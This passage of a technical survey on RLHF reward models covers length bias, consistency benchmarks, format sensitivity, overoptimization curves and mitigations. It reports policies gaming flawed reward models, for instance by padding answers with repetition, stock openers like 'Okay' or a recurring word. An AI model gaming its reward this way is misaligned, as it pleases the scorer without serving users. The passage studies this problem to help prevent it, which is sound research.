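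An ordinary held-out test reveals the first model's flaw. The second model scores respectably on that test, given how often labelers disagree, and its flaw shows up only on pairs where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

### How much of the reward is length

Singhal and colleagues measured the preference for longer answers in the three datasets they used for their five-epoch runs. They checked how often the longer answer in a pair was preferred, and how closely a trained reward model's scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt. They also compared the policy's answers before and after PPO.

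| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculating how much the average reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from writing longer answers. That estimate is rough, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same buckets. A run with three times the KL penalty kept answer lengths before and after training closer together, and 15% of its gain was unrelated to length. Stack's share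 may be larger because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

The researchers also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers for approaching a target length. Against the fine-tuned model, this policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favor length themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model produced longer text than the length-trained policy but won only 48% of comparisons.

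*Efficient RLHF* describes a similar problem with 150,000 samples from StackExchange, the source of the Stack answers. The researchers paired the top-voted answer with up to three others. The top answers were longer on average, "leading to trivial reward models." During PPO, policies often learned to repeat their answers, an easy way to make them longer. The paper reports that Hydra-PPO avoided this on the same data, so the bias toward length did not make repetition inevitable.

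### Trying to remove the length habit

Singhal and colleagues first tried changing PPO by raising the KL penalty, penalizing length, discarding long answers and rescaling the rewards. Answers were usually shorter than with ordinary PPO, but they were still longer than before training, and the policies received less reward. Penalizing length or discarding long answers made training fail on some datasets.

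Changing the reward model's training data had larger effects. One method balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. Another added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected answer to a prompt is labeled as better than a good answer to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's held-out accuracy and the correlation between its scores and answer length.

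| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing lowered the Stack reward model's held-out accuracy by eight points, but the policy trained against it beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons, with answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. The held-out pairs were still biased toward longer answers, so a model that stopped relying on length scored lower on them. A developer who chose between these two reward models by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that led to the worse policy.

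The benefit did not appear on every dataset. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons. Adding mismatched pairs helped on Stack (58%), made little difference on WebGPT (49%) and hurt on RLCD (44%).

### Answers to a different question

Both answers in a preference pair usually respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can learn what good answers look like without learning to check whether an answer fits the question. Mismatched pairs, which include an answer to a different prompt, address this gap.

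In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. They drew the prompts from four datasets covering technical questions, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, and used a text-similarity model to find pairs that were close but not equivalent.

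The benchmark has two measures. Response consistency is how often the reward model, given the RAM question, scores "random access memory" above "read-only memory." Instruction consistency is how often it scores "random access memory" higher after the RAM question than after the ROM question.

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Llama reward models | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
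| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The low instruction consistency is weak evidence of a flaw, because the metric compares scores across two prompts, whose zero points can differ. Response consistency compares two answers to one prompt, which is what reward models are trained to do, and the models barely beat chance on it. The human figures come from three of the researchers voting on 100 items.

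Replacing words with synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of similar training examples raised response consistency only to 57.3%. Training on examples in the benchmark's format worked better and also improved the policy. On 500 StackExchange questions, human raters preferred the new policy's answer 42.2% of the time and the original policy's 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The answers became more useful but hardly more factual. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, so the usual test would not have shown the improvement.

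Newer reward models seem much better at this task. One section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, mixes a good answer with three answers to slightly altered versions of the prompt. The highest-scoring model overall, an 8B reward model from Skywork, picked the right answer 98.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. The wrong answers in RewardBench 2 may be easier to spot than those in Contrast Instructions, but the best reward models no longer typically perform near chance.

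### Tests on new prompts

Older benchmarks reused prompts from well-known tests, which developers may have trained on or tuned their models toward. About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the gap arises because a model usually has to score the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If it does this for any single wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it does so for all three only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. Malik and colleagues also found that the two benchmarks' scores agreed less for other developers' models than for those they had trained themselves, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

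The Skywork model averaged 84.1%, but it scored 96.7% on safety, 77.6% on math and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Another section has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another.

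Higher benchmark scores predict better results when a reward model picks among finished answers. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tests when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores predict the results of policy training less reliably. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained against those models.

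### Sensitivity to wording and format

A benchmark can itself contain shortcuts. In the math section of the original RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer." Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above chance, so the reward model wasn't relying on format alone, but its original score had overstated its ability to judge solutions.

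The format swap is one of 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. Others paraphrase the text, introduce typing errors, put spaces around punctuation or rename the variables in a program. Some are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct code. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, and both large and small ones lost accuracy. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

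Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data had human ratings instead of pairs, so the loss for an answer $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$ was

$$L = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the importance of consistency.

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training: original → altered | Paraphrase training: original → altered |
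|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every section but raised it on altered pairs in every section except safety. The gains extended to alterations that did not resemble paraphrasing. When the researchers used the reward models to select the best of 64 answers, either as the output or as training data, a language-model judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons.

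### Biases inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also have biases that never appeared in its labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while another, built on Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, favored versions of "Freedom."

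Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was moderate, and even the Llama-based reward models' ten highest-ranked words included more about relationships (3.7 on average) than about achievement (2.3). Before any reward training, the Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

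To test whether preference data removes the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models, Christian and colleagues trained both with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and it mostly disappeared with about 100,000 pairs, but reward models based on Qwen still differed from both. The researchers used LoRA, so inherited preferences may fade faster when developers train all the weights.

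The biases a reward model inherits from its pretrained model matter most where the labels provide little guidance. Few labelers ever compare "love" with "freedom," for example, so those biases determine which word scores higher.

### Shortcuts in recent reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. For each grade-school math problem, they had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words).

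A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model was near chance when the correct solution was short and did much better when it was long. Several of the recent models were instead more likely to score the incorrect solution higher when the correct one was wordy.

Reward models still take other shortcuts. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think," the models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favored agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Scores also varied slightly with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models.

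### When length is what people want

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that people can have good reason to prefer longer answers, which may be more informative. For example, adding a warning against hot water to an answer about wine stains makes it longer and better. Some people also find lists easier to follow. A reward model that ignored these preferences would predict people's choices less accurately, and penalizing length could remove useful content.

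Raters may reward length because they can't easily judge the content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters take length as a sign of thoroughness when an answer is complex. The survey also cites work in which reward models that grade reasoning step by step gave longer steps higher scores, even when the logic was the same.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures style by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. These counts are easy to collect, but a correlation between score and length cannot show whether a reward model favors length itself or what the extra words say. The correlation can also mislead, as with the Skywork model, whose scores rose with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.27) even though it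 penalized wordiness in the math test.

The math test is more informative because it changes a response's length while keeping its answer correct. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to favor some lengths over others, as long as wordiness does not lead it to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Applying this standard requires knowing which answer is correct. In advice or creative writing, adding words nearly always changes the content as well.

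Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a spurious feature more generally as one that provides no information about an answer's true quality beyond what the prompt and the answer's other features provide. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features researchers measure. If they measure length but not the number of useful steps, length stands in for the steps and looks like a real cause of quality.

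Preference data alone may not determine whether a reward model should reward length or usefulness, a problem called underspecification. If every longer answer in a dataset also has more useful steps, separating the two requires new comparisons in which the longer answer is less useful.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Fein and colleagues removed some biases without retraining. They took the list of internal numbers that a reward model passes to its last layer and averaged it over wordy solutions, then over concise ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted that direction from the internal numbers $h$ for every new answer:

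$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Removing the wordiness direction reduced the gap between concise and wordy solutions, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new math problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. It failed for agreement with users because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

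Lamparth and colleagues warn that tests on a fixed set of answers can make such corrections look more successful than they are. Suppose a developer estimates that each extra token raises the score by $g$ on the test answers and subtracts that amount:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\cdot \text{length}(y).$$

On those answers, the new score no longer depends on length in the way the developer measured, so the correction automatically passes its own test. But a policy trained on the new score will write different answers, in which length may relate differently to the other features. The researchers prove that no score computed on the fixed answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy toward another shortcut or makes it worse, even if the true quality of every test answer is known.

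They demonstrated the problem by training a 3B Llama policy with GRPO against the Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their initial levels. With it, answers became shorter, but the policy became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Brevity may directly explain some of this, since dropping a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" saves tokens and a short answer leaves less room for reasoning. In either case, someone checking only answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

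Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of failure. They recommend testing a corrected reward model by using it to select answers or train a policy, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring changes in confidence and agreement with users as well as length and correctness.

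## What happens when a policy is optimized against a flawed reward model

A reward model that does well on a fixed set of answers can still fail once a policy trains against it, because training changes the answers the reward model has to score. The policy moves toward the highest-scoring answers, which include both good answers and ones the reward model overrates.

### Why training finds the errors

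Suppose a reward model judges almost every answer correctly but scores one answer in a thousand 10 points too high. Testing on held-out pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, since only about 0.2% of them contain such an answer. In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With a thousand samples, the probability of getting at least one overrated answer is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and that answer will usually be the one kept. PPO also shifts the policy toward overrated answers, but more gradually, because whenever the policy writes one, the update makes that answer more likely.

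This reward model has not overfitted, because it predicts preferences as well on held-out pairs as on its training pairs. Its flaws cause problems only when someone uses its scores to choose answers.

Small random errors would slow the policy's progress without reversing it. Gao and colleagues show this for a score $r$ that equals true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$. If both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

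$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r.$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2. A third of the apparent gain is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

This kind of noise can't explain why true quality would fall while the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better at the lengths labelers saw, but not at the much greater lengths the policy later writes. They mention seeing such overlong answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

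### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes during optimization, using InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold model in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

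The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves with the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the optimized policy and the one it started from. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning, respectively, the gold score's gain is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

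The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how quickly true reward improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Each method has its own values. The $\beta$ in these formulas is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers, $n$, and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

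| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

More than half the possible gain comes from the first four answers. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then declines slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Sampling 200 billion answers to one prompt is impractical, so over-optimization is a fairly small risk with best-of-n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can go well past the peak.

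Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training, which cannot be right. They kept it because the alternatives fit worse or needed an extra coefficient.

Comparing the two curves at equal KL is misleading, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two behaved much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before that score declined.

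One of their examples shows how irregular this is for a single prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge." Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes.

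The gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55, slightly above the sponge answer. The gold model is therefore flawed too, and the experiment measures only how far a small reward model's scores differ from a larger one's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models also came from the same family, so they may share errors that the gold score cannot reveal.

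### What postpones the decline

In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ in the example above would double the peak to 2.5 and move it from a KL of 6.25 to 25. Larger reward models had a similar effect, mainly letting the policy train further before the gains reversed. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, while for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ fell.

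More preference data also helped, although Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a rule for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. They also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. Held-out loss is therefore of some use as a warning, but a good value does not guarantee that the reward model will correctly score kinds of answers missing from the test set.

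Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The later experiment with generative reward models, in which the 8B policy declined long before the smaller ones, suggests that size does matter. But that experiment tracked the decline by training steps rather than KL and used a different kind of reward model, and Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so the effect of policy size remains an open question.

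The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given KL it raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping early, which is still useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can protect the policy depends on how extreme the reward model's errors get. If errors are light-tailed, with a chance of $e^{-t}$ that an answer is overrated by more than $t$ points, the reward model overrates one in 100 million answers by about 18 points or more. If errors are heavy-tailed, with a chance of $1/t^2$, it overrates one in 100 million by at least 10,000 points.

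Now let the policy give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This costs a KL of only about

$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \times \log 0.99 \approx 0.13,$$

less than choosing the better of two answers. In the light-tailed case, the average score rises by about 0.2 points. In the heavy-tailed case, it rises by at least 100, even though 99% of the answers are no different. No reasonable KL penalty would discourage that. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more real usefulness than the starting policy.

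The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline with ordinary reward models, so an absence of extreme errors is probably not enough to prevent that decline.

### Overoptimization with human preferences

Recent reward models trained on human preferences show the same rise and fall. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy on two tasks whose outputs a program cannot check. In the first, the policy replied to patients as a counselor, and the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgments. In the second, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model learned from readers' preferences.

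The reward model's score rose throughout the 200 training steps on both tasks, counseling and story writing. On MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, the counseling policy's score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training. The story-writing policy's score on a creative writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies opened with "Okay," up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic," regardless of the prompt.

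Neither habit would look like an error in a single preference pair, since a reply can reasonably begin with "Okay," and a labeler who sees one story set in space has no reason to object. The harm comes from repetition across thousands of answers, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect.

### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues left open how far a given amount of preference data lets a policy improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model of the problem. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has labels for $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL of at most $K$. The gain in average true reward,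 $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Either the KL budget or the data can be the limit, and raising the other one does not help.

The proof treats the limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality that relates the change in an average to the KL divergence between two distributions. For any positive number $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

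The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

For the data, the argument starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabeled one yields only average reward. The policy can do no better than to pick the best labeled answer relevant to the prompt, and there are on average at most $2pM$ of these. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a normal distribution grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, because each new maximum is harder to exceed. This gives the same inequality as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

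Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the limit, for example by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which uses all $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those answers. The policy then favors the highest-ranked relevant answers as far as its KL budget allows. Noisy labels weaken the guarantee but leave its form unchanged, because an answer's share of wins still estimates its rank well when it is compared with enough others.

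If data are the limit and every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), the bound with 600 comparisons is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 1{,}201}$, or $3.77\sigma$. With 300,000, it is $5.16\sigma$. Collecting 500 times as many labels therefore raises the bound by about 37%, and doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%. If only one answer in 200 is relevant, the same 500-fold increase roughly doubles the bound, though from a much lower starting point.

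The researchers tested the prediction with a 70B gold reward model and Qwen proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons and the largest had 300,000, drawn from 1,000 prompts. In the noisy datasets, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's choice. For each proxy, the researchers sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of $n$ at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. They fitted four curves to these peaks, and the table shows the share of variation each curve explained.

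| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The predicted curve also fit the 4B proxy well, at 0.972 with exact labels. For the 0.6B proxy, the data are insufficient to distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, so the firmest result is that the gains grow very slowly with the number of labels. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human labels.

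The theory also describes an ideal reward model, better than any that exists, which scores each answer at exactly its expected true reward given the labels. Optimizing harder against this model never lowers the expected true reward, so the theory's bound levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. A developer can read the bound as an estimate of what the data could support at the best stopping point. It implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

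### Why a reward model goes stale

As training proceeds, the policy's answers look less like the ones labelers compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Its accuracy on the original held-out pairs stays the same, because neither the pairs nor the reward model has changed.

More labels for the old policy's answers would not fully solve this. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the training answers. When people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a single score per answer can't match them all, so the fitted scores are a compromise that the most common pairs influence most.

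Suppose people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No set of three scores can match all three preferences, because a 73% preference corresponds to a score margin of 1, and two such margins imply that A beats C 88% of the time. If the policy mostly writes B, nearly all the informative pairs compare B with A or C, and the fitted margin between A and C is close to 2. If the policy then learns to avoid B, most of its pairs compare A with C, and the best-fitting margin is close to 0. A reward model trained on the first policy's answers would therefore push the second policy toward A over C, even though people are evenly split between them.

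Munos and colleagues propose a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. It doesn't have to compromise between pairs, because it can assign each pair its own probability. But it still has to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, so it removes only one of the two causes of staleness.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

The obvious remedy is to collect labels for the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue, as Ouyang and colleagues and Meta did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gain is

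$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$. With $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 5$, going from one round to two adds 1.04, and going from two to four adds another 1.04, so each new round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. It must fail for very large $k$, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains.

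*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7B gold model, reward models of 70M and 160M parameters, and a 410M policy. Each round added the gold model's labels for answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round's policy restarted from the fine-tuned model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with every method.

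Training each reward model on the labels from every round so far worked best. But this gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, so its advantage may come as much from having more data as from having newer data. Training on only the latest round's labels is a better test of whether newer data helps, because the dataset stays the same size, and this version still avoided the first round's collapse. Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did not clearly beat using the newest one.

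The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable, although it throws away the previous round's progress. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then, its outputs varied too little for a better reward model to have much to reinforce. A developer who notices overoptimization late should therefore go back to an earlier policy as well as retrain the reward model.

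These models were small, and the labels were free. With human labelers, each round reintroduces the delay and expense that the reward model was supposed to avoid.

### Training on deliberately bad answers

Another approach is to look for the reward model's mistakes before optimizing a policy against it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, which trains an extra policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these to the preference data as rejected answers, each paired with a normal answer to the same prompt, and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search stopped finding new weaknesses.

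The method needs no new human labels, because it assumes that answers of this kind are bad. In a check on three leading reward models, human raters agreed with this assumption in 79% to 100% of cases.

Policies trained against the resulting 8B reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the usual test would not have shown this improvement either.

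Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours in these experiments, 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM requires training another policy and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672, three times as much. That is a lot of extra compute for a small gain in peak quality. Adv-RM makes more sense for a developer who cannot measure true quality often enough to stop training at the right moment, or who plans to use the same reward model for many runs.

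Adv-RM also depends on the two reward models disagreeing, so, like an ensemble, it will miss a bad answer that both overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among those answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to recognize exploitative answers from the reward model's internal numbers.

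### Updating the reward model without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) introduces R2M, a method designed to keep the reward model current with almost no extra computation. As the policy writes an answer, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. R2M passes the last layer's hidden states to the reward model, where a small added module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer, leaving the large network in between frozen.

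The length-adjusted win rate of an 8B Llama policy trained with RLOO rose from 28.4% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%.

The policy's internal numbers seem to account for a good part of the gain. Updating only the scoring layer, without those numbers, gave the Llama policy a 31.0% win rate. Replacing them with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4%, lower than with ordinary RLOO.

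R2M's weakness is that its labels come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, it treats the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest as the chosen and rejected answers. If the reward model overrated the long wine stain answer that recommends hot water, R2M would label that answer as the winner and train the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Self-labeling can make a mostly correct reward model more consistent on new answers, which may explain the higher accuracy, but it adds no information about what people want.

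R2M also includes a loss term that widens the gaps between scores, so the higher rewards during training are not evidence of better answers. The policies moved further from the reference policy than under ordinary RLOO. Judging by the win rates, this did no harm within the length of these runs, but testing for overoptimization would require training for longer and checking whether true quality holds up.

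*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that labels the policy's answers in a similar way. SAVE estimates the average score for each prompt, labels answers well above it as good and answers well below it as bad, and uses these labels to update the reward model. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. SAVE has the same limitation, because the labels depend on the reward model's own scores.

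### Penalizing bad habits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues used two separate language models to adjust the reward model's scores without new human labels. Every five training steps, the first reviewed 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one habit to a list. The second checked every new answer against that list, and each habit it found lowered the answer's score by half a point.

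| | MindEval: peak → final | Creative writing: peak → final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

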